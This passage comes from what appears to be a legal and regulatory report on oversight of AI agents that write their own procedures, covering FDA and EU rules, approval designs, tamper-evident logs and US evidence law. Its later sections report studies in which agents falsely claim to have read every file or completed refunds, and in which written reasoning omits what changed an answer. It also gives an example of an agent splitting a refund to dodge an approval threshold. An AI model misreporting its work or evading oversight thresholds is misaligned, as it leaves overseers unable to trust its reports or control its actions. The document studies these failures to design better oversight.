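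The agent's error was an omission, which is harder to spot in a draft than a wrong temperature because the reviewer must already know that the missing requirement exists. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*, quotes the lawyer Kalie Richardson, who did not think that FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. Richardson thought the problem was that nobody reviewed them and that nobody at the company knew enough to see what was wrong. An approver therefore needs a list of legal requirements from a source other than the agent that wrote the draft.

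Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time FDA wrote to it. FDA said that if the company resumes production and uses AI for work such as developing procedures, "an authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an agent.

FDA described its warning letter to Purolea as notice of its findings and a chance to correct them. It gave the company 15 working days to respond, invited further information, and warned that seizure of products or an injunction could follow. The letter is good evidence of how FDA reads its own regulations, and another drug company that leaves AI-written procedures unreviewed can hardly claim surprise. But the letter is not a court judgment, so it does not settle whether a court would agree, and it does not bind a retailer or a debt collector. The insistence on a human is FDA's interpretation, since Section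 211.22 gives the power of approval to a "quality control unit" and does not mention humans, presumably because its drafters had no reason to consider anything else.

The letter also can't show how FDA would treat a well-run plant that made the same mistake. The investigators saw insects, filth and leaves inside the facility, and a loading door that exposed the manufacturing area to the outdoors. Purolea released products without testing them for microbes, relied on suppliers' certificates it had never verified, and sold unapproved drugs for shingles and genital herpes. The AI findings fill three paragraphs of a long letter, although *Use of AI Agents leads to the first FDA Warning Letter*, a trade newsletter from ECA, treats the case as a landmark. Purolea would probably have received a warning even if a person had written every document.

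### What drug-manufacturing rules require of a written procedure

The regulations behind the letter describe the whole life of a procedure:

1. The department concerned drafts the procedure, reviews it and approves it.
2. The quality control unit, which also has the power to reject ingredients and finished drugs, reviews and approves it separately.
3. Staff follow the procedure and document each step when they perform it.
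4. Staff record and justify any deviation.
5. Before the company releases a batch, the quality control unit checks the production records against the approved procedures.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.100 Written procedures; deviations* (2001) requires the two approvals, including for "any changes". The same section, as reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 21.211.100 Written procedures; deviations*, also requires that the procedure be followed and deviations justified. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires the check before release. Under eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the unit must approve or reject all procedures that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Medical gases have separate regulations, but eCFR's *§ 213.100 Written procedures; deviations* requires the same approval steps.

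An agent can help with the drafting. But an agent that writes a procedure at runtime starts following it as soon as it has written it, skipping the review and both approvals. Without an approved text, the later steps serve little purpose.

Suppose an approved procedure requires an operator to mix an ointment for 20 minutes, but the operator finds lumps and mixes for 30. The operator has to record and justify the extra ten minutes, and the quality control unit considers them before it releases the batch. Now suppose an agent runs the mixer and writes a new plan for every batch. If it writes "mix for 30 minutes" and then does so, the record shows no deviation, although nobody at the company decided that 30 minutes was safe. The quality control unit also has no approved text to compare with the record.

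The company could keep the 20-minute procedure in force and treat the agent's plan as a deviation that a person must justify. This works if the agent departs from the procedure occasionally. If it does so on every batch, people still have to review every plan, but later. A better solution is to test the ointment at different mixing times and approve a range, say 20 to 35 minutes. The agent can then choose 30 minutes without changing the procedure, and the company has evidence that the whole range is safe.

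### Europe's unfinished rule

European regulators have proposed stricter rules for making medicines. PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* would add a chapter on AI to the European Union's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). It covers "critical" uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity, and excludes generative AI and large language models, the technology behind most current agents, from all of them. In other uses, qualified staff must always be responsible for making sure that the output is suitable.

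The draft does not discuss agents that write procedures. A manufacturer could argue that drafting a procedure is not critical if a qualified person checks the text before anyone uses it, because the agent then affects the medicine only through that person's decision. The argument fails for an agent that writes a mixing plan and also runs the mixer, because that agent affects the medicine directly.

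Annex 22 is not yet in force, and its ban on language models in critical uses may not survive. The consultation ended in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. ISPE, an industry association for pharmaceutical engineers, asked regulators to allow these uses if a company can justify them by a risk assessment. Many others also opposed a categorical ban, according to Paris (2026) in *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled an expert workshop for June 30 and July 1, 2026. The workshop questions, published in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, include how much human oversight a company still needs once it has automated safeguards, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of the two. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, give early 2027 as the publication date. Until then, a manufacturer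 can't safely assume that the ban will stay or that it will be removed.

### A person approves every procedure

In the Purolea letter, FDA in effect demanded this arrangement, at least for procedures that affect a drug. It is also the easiest arrangement to explain to a court, because a named person with authority read the procedure and adopted it before the agent acted, and that person, unlike the agent, can testify about the reasons.

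An agent may write more procedures than a company's staff can properly review. Suppose it writes 2,000 a day and a proper review takes six minutes. The reviews would take 200 hours a day, which is the work of 25 people who each read for eight hours without a break. With only five reviewers working those hours, each procedure would get 72 seconds. The approval records may look much the same in both cases, apart from the timestamps.

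Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority accepts that continuous human oversight of everything agents do "becomes impractical at scale." Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also warns of alert fatigue and of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has been reliable. Better agents can therefore make reviewers worse at catching faults, because someone who has approved 500 sound plans in a row has little reason to expect a fault in the next one.

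More review time doesn't always help. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a European drug company with an AI tool that rated the risk of manufacturing deviations. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked reasonable. A periodic review then showed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low, though some should have been rated high. The site did packaging, but the tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, and it lowered the score when words such as "sterile" were missing. This is one consultant's account of one client, and it gives no error rate. But even a conscientious reviewer can repeatedly miss this kind of error, because it shows only when somebody compares a few hundred decisions.

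A company that relies on reviewers therefore has to check the reviewers too. Under the PIC/S draft, if a company tests a model less because a human makes the final decision, it should monitor that person's training and consistency "like any other manual process." For the most critical work, the person may have to review or test every output. Bhandari considers monitoring reviewers harder than testing the model, since software testing is familiar work for most teams and few have ever had to prove that a human reviewer is consistent. IMDA recommends regular audits of human approvals. Its May 2026 update, summarized in Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), suggests tracking how often reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

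These figures are easy to interpret if the company knows roughly how often the agent makes mistakes. If 25 reviewers share 2,000 procedures a day, each gets 80. If 2% are defective, each reviewer should see about 32 defective procedures in a month of 20 working days, and a reviewer who rejected none was almost certainly not reading them. If the company doesn't know the defect rate, it can add some deliberately faulty procedures to the queue and count how many each reviewer catches. Opposing lawyers can ask for the same figures, so a company that collects them must act on them.

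### A person approves templates

Approving templates lets people spend their time on the text that matters most. At two hours each, 40 templates a month take 80 hours, about half of one full-time job. Approving every individual procedure would take 4,000 hours a month. Two hours is also long enough to try the template on some awkward cases and record the reasons for its steps.

For tasks that follow a regular process, IMDA advises organizations to define standard operating procedures that the agent must follow, rather than letting it choose every step. It reasons that an agent with more freedom is less predictable and so more likely to make mistakes. It cites Grab, a Singapore-based technology company that built an agent framework around such procedures.

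The main weakness is that an error in a template spreads to every procedure based on it. If 40 templates govern all 2,000 daily procedures, each covers an average of 50 a day, so one bad template can affect 1,000 transactions in a month. People who review every procedure may miss the same error, but they have 1,000 chances to notice it.

A sound template can also be used where it doesn't fit, as the risk-rating tool was at the packaging site. The client in Pharmaceutical Online's column responded by requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site it had not been trained on. A template's approval should likewise list the products, customers or sites it covers, and software should stop the agent from using it elsewhere. The approver should also see a sample of finished procedures, because if the template has a blank for "any further checks", the approver can't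 tell from the template what the agent will put there.

FDA has not addressed templates directly, but it demands that a human clear "any output or recommendations," which could include the manufacturing steps a drug company's agent chooses within a template. A company whose agent only picks a value from a tested and approved range has a better argument, because the quality control unit has already approved every value the agent can choose.

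### A second automated system checks each procedure

An automated checker can read all 2,000 procedures before the agent acts, and it doesn't get tired. The checker can be ordinary software that applies fixed rules, such as blocking any plan without a step that compares dates of birth. It can also be another AI model that judges the plan. According to Baker McKenzie, Singapore's updated framework distinguishes these two kinds of control in its advice on choosing safeguards. Fixed rules are easy to defend because they give the same answer every time, but they catch only the defects that somebody foresaw. They can also pass a plan that contains the words "compare dates of birth" but compares the wrong ones. A model can detect a problem that nobody foresaw, but it can also approve a bad plan for reasons that are hard to reconstruct.

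A model that checks procedures is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent that wrote them. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 procedures leave out an essential step. A checker that misses one such defect in ten lets 4 through. If the checker uses the same underlying model as the agent, and both overlook the requirement for the step, the checker might let 32 through. If Purolea had asked a second copy of its agent to review the documents, the copy could easily have overlooked process validation too. A company can reduce this risk by giving the checker a list of requirements written by a qualified person and by testing the checker on procedures with known faults.

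False alarms take up people's time. If the better checker also flags 5% of the 1,960 sound procedures, people have to review those 98 as well as the 36 defective ones it catches. At six minutes each, the 134 reviews take a little over 13 hours a day, less than the work of two people.

A checker can't supply the judgment of someone with authority to adopt a procedure. A company can authorize the checker to release plans automatically, but adoption then depends on who approved the checker and what that person knew about its errors.

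Regulators have so far treated automated checking as an addition to human approval. IMDA suggests using agents to monitor other agents, but as a complement to human oversight. FDA's letter rules out an automated check as the only approval for drug procedures. EMA has put the question to experts but has not yet published a final rule. The United Kingdom's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026) mentions that regulators are experimenting with "monitoring agents" to verify compliance. These experiments do not show that regulators would accept a company's own checker in place of a person.

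### People approve only high-risk steps

Under this arrangement, the agent writes and follows its own procedure but stops for permission at certain points. IMDA recommends these checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, like final decisions in healthcare, and for irreversible actions, like deleting data or making a payment. It also recommends them for unusual behavior, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The DRCF paper calls for clear thresholds for when an agent must seek human approval.

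The British support is tentative, because the DRCF states that its paper does not indicate any member's policy. But according to the paper, the data protection regulator's existing rules require "meaningful human involvement", which a reviewer who approves everything unread would struggle to show. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) points out that the competition regulator had already issued practical guidance on March 9, 2026, for businesses that deploy agents.

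If 100 of the 2,000 daily procedures contain a high-risk step, reviewing them at six minutes each takes ten hours. But the reviewers have to receive the right 100. In Bhandari's example, the tool rated some deviations too low, so if the client had sent only high-risk deviations to its quality team, nobody would have looked at those. A person or a fixed rule, not the agent, should therefore decide what counts as high risk. The rule also has to cover combinations of steps. Otherwise, if refunds above $500 need a supervisor's approval, an agent can split a $900 refund into two payments of $450 and make both without approval.

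People who approve a single step may also know too little about the steps before it. At the collection agency whose agent texted the wrong James Carter, a supervisor who approved each text would see a name, phone number and amount that were consistent with each other, but would not see that the agent never compared dates of birth. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data. This helps busy reviewers, but the request still has to show which required checks the agent completed and what it found. For complicated tasks, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan before work begins.

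Drug manufacturers can't rely only on approving one dangerous step partway through, because the quality control unit must approve all procedures that affect the drug's quality.

| Arrangement | Review time per day for 2,000 procedures | How it tends to fail | Position of regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every procedure | 200 hours | Reviewers approve without reading | FDA requires it for AI-written drug procedures; IMDA considers constant oversight impractical at scale |
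| A person approves templates | 4 hours | One error spreads to every task | IMDA recommends set procedures for agents; FDA has not addressed templates |
| A second system checks each procedure | About 13 hours, for flagged cases | The checker shares the agent's blind spots | IMDA supports it as an addition; FDA does not accept it alone; EMA undecided |
| People approve only high-risk steps | 10 hours | Risky steps fall below the threshold | IMDA recommends it; DRCF favors it but not as policy; not enough under US drug rules |

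### Combining the arrangements

A drug manufacturer has little choice about approval, but it can control how many procedures need it. If its agent drafts 40 standing procedures a month, the quality control unit can review each one properly. If the agent writes a new procedure for every batch, the unit will soon have too little time for proper review, like the five reviewers with 72 seconds each.

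Companies outside such strict rules can combine the other three arrangements. People approve the templates, software checks every procedure against them, and people review the flagged cases and the high-risk steps. On the figures above, this takes about 27 hours a day, or between three and four full-time reviewers instead of 25. The collection agency's identity-matching template already fits this pattern, but the agency should also have a named compliance manager approve the match and record why it should prevent mistaken identity. If the agency later has to prove that its procedures were suited to preventing the error, it can call the manager to explain the match and the employee who decided a doubtful account to explain that decision.

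The approvers need enough knowledge to recognize what a draft leaves out, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse it. A company can undermine that authority by, for example, setting a daily quota that reviewers can meet only by approving nearly everything. The company should also decide what the agent does when no reviewer is available. If the agent goes ahead after ten minutes without an answer, a procedure can take effect without anyone's approval when reviewers are busy.

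## Keeping records that prove what was planned and done

An approved template establishes what an agent was supposed to do, but a company needs an execution log to prove what the agent did on a particular day. The log records the agent's instructions, plan, actions and results in real time. When the agent writes its procedure at runtime, the log may be the only evidence that the procedure existed, because the agent discards its plan when the task ends.

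### What the log has to contain

A good log lets a stranger reconstruct one task from beginning to end a year later. For the collection agency whose agent texted the wrong James Carter, that would take eight kinds of entry:

| Entry | Example from the Carter account | Use in a later dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's standing instructions, the template version and the hospital's file as the agent received it | Establishes what the agency told the agent to do |
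| Model version | The vendor's exact name for the model, and its settings | Identifies the system an expert would examine |
| Plan | The steps for confirming identity, saved before the first search | Proves that a procedure existed and what it required |
| Changes | The old and new text when the agent drops the address check | Establishes which plan was in force when the agent sent the text |
| Tool calls | The exact search, including the missing date of birth | Shows whether the agent followed the plan |
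| Results | Both men named James Carter whom the search found | Shows what information the agent had |
| Approvals | Who or what cleared the message, and what the approver saw | Separates a person's decision from an automatic one, which prosecutors also want to know |
| Times | The time of every entry, from one synchronized clock | Establishes the order of events |

The agency should save a copy of the search results, because a link to the commercial database will lead to different results once the database changes.

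The software around the agent should write the log, and the agent should not be able to edit it. If the agent writes the log, an entry such as "compared dates of birth" doesn't prove that the agent compared them. When an agent searches a database, it sends a request to another program, which runs the search and returns the results. That program can record the request and the results.

Some agents also delegate work to other agents, called subagents, and the records may be stored in different places. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that vendors' coding tools store subagents' activity in different ways, and had to gather those separate records before they could tell which files the agents had read. If a subagent ran the search for Carter and the agency kept only the main agent's log, the agency couldn't prove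 what the search covered.

### Proving that the plan came first

A date in a log is only as trustworthy as the people who control the log. An employee with the right password could write a careful plan in December and date it July. The law firm in *Rabuck* lost its defense because of a late date on a printout, so opposing lawyers have good reason to ask whether an earlier date is genuine.

A company can answer with hashing and outside timestamps. A hash function is a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short code. A common one, SHA-256, gives a code of 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a completely different one. There is no known practical way to recover the text from the code or to write a second text that matches it. The company can therefore send the code to an independent timestamping service without revealing the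 plan. For Carter's account, the sequence might be:

1. At 10:14:02 the agent writes its plan. The agency's software computes the hash, which begins 7f3a.
2. At 10:14:03 the timestamping service returns a digitally signed receipt with the code and the time.
3. The software, which has blocked the agent until now, lets it begin searching.
4. At 10:14:40 the agent sends the text message, and the phone company records the time.
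5. A year later, Carter's lawyer runs the same formula on the plan that the agency produced in court. If the whole code matches the receipt, the plan existed at least 37 seconds before the message.

A dishonest company could still timestamp two plans for every account, one careful and one careless, and produce only the careful one. To prevent this, the software can include each entry's hash in the next entry, linking the entries in a chain. If someone later alters or removes an entry, all the hashes after it change and no longer match the outside receipts. Carter's lawyer can then ask for the whole chain and look for a second plan.

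Obtaining a receipt for every plan may be slow or expensive. A company that obtains one each hour can still prove that nobody rewrote the records after Carter complained the next day, which is usually the more important thing to prove. It can't prove that a plan at 10:14:02 came before a message at 10:14:40, because someone could have rearranged the two entries before the 11:00 receipt.

None of this improves the plan. The agent's original plan, which matched only a name and a city, would pass all of these checks.

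### Why running the agent again is not a substitute

If a company kept no log and ran the agent again on the same account to produce a plan for the court, the new plan could be quite different from the original. A language model generates text piece by piece, usually with some random choice among likely continuations. The company can often reduce this randomness, but small differences in how the vendor's computers process a request can still change a word, and an early change can alter every step that follows.

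Smyth and colleagues gave each model the same task, with the same files, 20 times, and repeated this for five tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 opened every file in 47 of its 100 runs. If it had been consistent on each task, that total would be a multiple of 20, so on at least one task it opened every file in some runs but not in others.

Since the event, the vendor may also have updated or withdrawn the model, the agency may have edited its instructions, and the database may now list Carter's new number. Even if a rerun produced an identical plan, that would prove only that the agent could have written it on the day. Repeated runs are useful instead for measuring how often the agent writes a sound plan.

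### FINRA's advice and the duty to keep written supervisory procedures

FINRA (2025) gives brokerage firms some official advice on these records in a new section on generative AI in its annual oversight report, published that December. The report warns of the problems of approval, authority and traceability that Ruppert later repeated. It also warns that agents may store or disclose sensitive data, lack specialist knowledge, pursue a badly designed goal at investors' expense, or produce biased results or hallucinations (false information presented as fact).

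The report suggests that firms store logs of prompts and outputs "for accountability and troubleshooting", track which model version they used and when, and have people check outputs regularly. For agents, it suggests that firms consider how to track actions and decisions, monitor access to data and systems, and restrict what an agent can do. An agent's prompts and outputs might include the sentence "I checked the client's risk profile" without showing whether the agent opened the profile, so the firm also needs a record of tool calls and their results.

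FINRA's Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. Firms also have to keep written supervisory procedures, which are standing rules on who reviews what. A log of an AI agent's work can't replace these procedures. Suppose a firm's agent writes a new plan each evening for reviewing the day's trades. After a year the firm has about 250 plans and a complete record of what the agent did with them. But that record contains no rule that a supervisor must read it, and no instructions for what the supervisor should do if the agent skips the riskiest accounts. The firm's written procedures have to cover both, and the log then helps to prove that supervisors followed them. The log would serve the same purpose under the securities statute's defense for supervisors.

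This example is close to current practice. In a later post, Ruppert lists trade-surveillance agents among the types of agent firms are beginning to explore. Such an agent is part of a firm's supervisory system, and FINRA says that when a firm uses AI in that system, its procedures "may consider the integrity, reliability and accuracy of the AI model".

The suggestions on logging use the word "may," and both publications state that they create no new legal requirements, so a firm doesn't break a rule merely by ignoring the suggestions. But if an agent misses a year of insider trading and the firm can't say which model it used or what the agent examined, the firm will struggle to show that its system was reasonable.

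### Whether an agent's explanation reveals its reasons

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To a lawyer, this text can look like a careful employee's notes. Researchers have tested whether it reveals what led to the answer, often by planting a hint and checking whether the reasoning mentions that the model used it.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit something that changed the answer.

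Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint was that a Stanford professor favored that answer, and another was that it came from an answer key obtained without authorization. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. That rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

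The type of hint also made a large difference. The models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was the unauthorized answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. This result should worry a company whose agent reviews its own decisions. If a retailer's agent refuses a refund, and then refuses again on appeal mainly because it refused before, its explanation may mention only the return window.

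Models also mentioned the hint less often in their final answers than in their reasoning. A keyword search, which is a rougher measure, found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A company that saves only the final answers loses most of these disclosures, so it should also save the reasoning if the vendor makes it available.

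The percentages depend heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and no one labeled the cases by hand to settle which rate was right. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in the new experiment, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests three reasons: more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model between the two studies.

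Planted hints in exam questions are also very different from ordinary business tasks. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't perform well without it. An identity check may be such a task if each search depends on the last result. An explanation for a quick judgment, such as which of two job applicants seems more promising, deserves less trust. Even if explanations are faithful on average, a court can't tell from the average whether a particular explanation is an exception.

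An agent's later account of what it did is not a reliable record. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, although the hints had demonstrably influenced their answers.

Many procedure-based defenses depend more on what the agent did than on why. This helps defendants, because a lawyer can compare a plan with the logged tool calls but can't use the log to confirm a stated motive. Motive is central in a discrimination case, so the company needs other evidence there. It could rerun several hundred applications, changing only the applicant's name, and see whether the agent's decisions change. This method is much like the one used in the hint experiments, and it doesn't rely on the agent's explanation.

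### Agents that misreport their own work

An agent can also be wrong about what it did, which threatens a procedure-based defense more directly. Smyth and colleagues tested eight commercial and four open-weight models on tasks such as a security audit of a billing service. They asked each agent to review a set of files and report how it had done so, then compared the report with the recorded tool calls. The files were small enough for every model to handle, and the prompts put no pressure on the agents to hide anything.

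The agent left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The test was lenient, since a file counted as opened if the agent read a single line found nowhere else. Of the incomplete reviews, 80.4% ended in a misleading report. In about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in most of the other misleading reports it didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted by the researchers about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

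Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar problem in simulated customer service. Of 9,876 conversations, 1,730 failed, judging by the final state of the database. In 45% of the airline failures and 47% of the retail failures, the agent told the customer it had completed the task. One agent, for example, announced a $686 refund that did not exist. Such false claims occurred in about 6% of all conversations.

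The rate was only 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that independent checks discourage false reports, but the telecom tasks may have differed in other ways. Advani calls for testing more such settings before drawing a causal conclusion.

Having a second AI model read the transcript was not an effective check. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, no AI judge scored above 0.65 on the customer-service conversations, even when given the full task specification. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as proof of success.

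Evidence from AI research agents is more alarming but less reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected. It also cautions that most such findings rest on expert review or a single AI judge. The file counts and database checks in the other two studies are more reliable because software calculated them from the records. Smyth and colleagues, however, used an AI judge to classify the wording of the reports, so their 80.4% figure is less certain than their 67.9% figure.

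A company should therefore not base its defense on an agent's own account. Suppose the retailer's agent ends its work on the heater claim with the message "I confirmed that the item was not faulty and referred the case to a supervisor." The retailer can prove the referral if the supervisor's queue recorded it, and can prove that the agent asked about a fault if the chat record contains the question. If neither record exists, the retailer has no reliable evidence of either step, and a manager who repeats the agent's message under oath adds no more than the manager's statement did in *Reichert*.

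The retailer's lawyer should make this comparison before filing anything. If the company tells a court that its agent consulted a supervisor, and the other side finds no record of this in the log, the judge may doubt everything else the company has said.

### Getting a log admitted in a US court

A company that wants to use its log in court must also satisfy the rules of evidence. Hearsay is a statement a person made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove the statement is true. Courts usually exclude it, but Rule 803(6) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for business records. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of its regular activity and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian or another qualified witness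 must testify to or certify these facts. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or method was untrustworthy.

Different parts of an execution log raise different problems:

- An employee's note approving a message is a person's statement, so it needs the exception. It should qualify if the company records every approval in the same way.
- The plan is a set of instructions. The company offers it to prove that the steps existed, not that anything in it is true, so it is generally not hearsay.
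- Times and tool calls recorded by software are not a person's statements, and courts commonly treat automatic records of this kind as outside the hearsay rule.
- An agent's sentence such as "the dates of birth matched" is the most difficult part. It resembles testimony, but no person said it.

The committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process (Judge Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes instead to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, because no rule now squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit (Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). A company would then need a hearsay exception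 to use its agent's sentence about the dates of birth as evidence. If it relied on the business-records exception, the other side could cite the research on false reports to argue that the source was untrustworthy.

The company also has to authenticate the log by showing that it is what the company says it is. Rule 902(13) allows a certificate in place of a live witness for output from an electronic process, but the certificate doesn't establish that the contents are reliable. In *Abdul Crawford*, the collector's instructions failed partly because nobody had authenticated them, so a company should know in advance who can explain and certify its logging software.

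Rule 901(b)(9) also allows a party to authenticate a log by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a memo on whether to abolish that rule because it confuses authenticity with reliability. According to the memo, abolition could have unintended consequences for "simple machine-generated evidence", a category that would include most timestamps and tool calls.

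The committee has also proposed a new Rule 707 so that parties can't avoid the reliability test for expert testimony by offering AI output without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that public comment closed in February 2026. According to Furman, the committee revised the draft in May 2026 but decided not to advance it.

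Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily have to call an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence. The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. An agent's conclusion that two sets of medical records belonged to the same patient might count, but a list of database searches probably would not.

Proposed FRE 707 may never take effect, so companies should prepare under the existing rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts any version more than three years away. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. The draft can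 still help companies anticipate a skeptical judge's questions, because its explanatory note addresses what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

### What the other side can obtain

A company that keeps complete logs should expect its opponents to read them. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, at least when a lawyer or the lawyer's agent prepares it. An execution log made in the ordinary course of business normally qualifies for neither protection.

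The leading ruling gives companies little reason to expect more protection when an employee asks an AI system to analyze an incident afterwards. Bradley Heppner, an executive facing fraud charges, had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare reports on possible defense strategies after learning that he was a target of the investigation. FBI agents seized about 31 documents of these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read them.

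Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect the exchanges and disclose them to third parties. Heppner had also acted without direction from his lawyers, and sending them the documents later did not make the documents privileged. The lack of direction also defeated the work-product claim.

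The decision comes from one trial court and concerns a publicly available chatbot. Rakoff acknowledged disagreeing with an earlier decision from the same district that did not require a lawyer's direction for work-product protection. Under his opinion, the result could differ when a lawyer directs the use of the AI system, because the system might then resemble an expert who assists the lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also applies to some business services that let nonlawyers ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers oversee any use of AI in legal matters. If the collection agency wants an agent to investigate why it texted the wrong Carter, its lawyer should commission the work, on a service with confidential terms. Even then, the other side could obtain the original log.

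That log could help either party. If Carter's lawyer obtains the records for all 20,000 accounts, they may show that the agent almost always followed the agency's template. But they might also show that the search returned two men named James Carter, that the employee who approved the message had the request open for three seconds, and that the software had flagged six similar mistakes in the previous month. The lawyer could then argue that the agency ignored a warning.

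Keeping fewer records to be safer is a poor strategy for a company that will have the burden of proof. Even when the claimant has that burden, a company that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalize it for deleting any.

Keeping every record forever puts people's privacy at risk. Carter's log contains his date of birth and someone else's medical debt, and a breach would expose both. The agency can limit who may read the logs and delete them on a fixed schedule after the deadline for lawsuits has passed, provided it has a reliable way to suspend deletion when a dispute begins. It can't save space by keeping only hashes of the plans, because nobody can recover a plan from its hash.

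## Testing whether agent-written procedures work and are followed

An execution log shows what an agent did on one account. To prove that its agent's procedures generally work, a company has to test many of them. A court or regulator will use the results to ask whether the procedures' steps could reasonably be expected to prevent the error, and whether the agent followed them.

As the text to the wrong James Carter showed, an agent can follow its own plan perfectly even when the plan doesn't work. Suppose the collection agency compares 200 such plans with the log and finds that the agent followed 198 of them, but 20 of the plans didn't require comparing dates of birth. Adherence is 99%, yet one plan in ten could lead the agent to send a demand to the wrong person. Adherence is also easy to inflate with vague plans. If the only step is "confirm the debtor's identity", almost any search complies.

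Both tests therefore need a standard that the agent didn't write. To test adherence, the agency can compare the log with the steps its approved template requires. To test quality, it can set up accounts with known traps, such as two debtors with the same name in the same city, and check whether the plan would avoid the trap if followed exactly.

### How well agents follow procedures they are given

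Most research tests whether agents follow a procedure that somebody else wrote. The early results were poor. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) set 663 tasks in which an agent had to check certain conditions before acting, such as a customer's age before booking a driving test. GPT-4o passed 69% of them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49%. To pass, the agent had to run the required checks, not just guess correctly that a customer was eligible. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) found average success rates of 27% and 48% for two common agent designs on more than 1,800 tasks modeled on industrial procedures.

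Later models have been given harder tests. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) contains 50 tasks based on a payments company's workflows. The agent must find the applicable rules among 789 documents, some out of date, and can use 601 business tools. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 64.0% of its runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%.

A run counts as a success only if the agent reaches the goal without breaking a rule on the way. In one example, an account holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent that pays a $60 fee has broken the rule, even if a refund later restores the balance.

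A low violation rate can also be misleading, because an agent that does very little breaks few rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test using customer-management software, the model that best avoided prohibited actions did so on 95.2% of the relevant tasks but ranked 14th overall. A company should therefore report both how often its agent finished the work and how often it followed the rules.

### Right results reached by the wrong route

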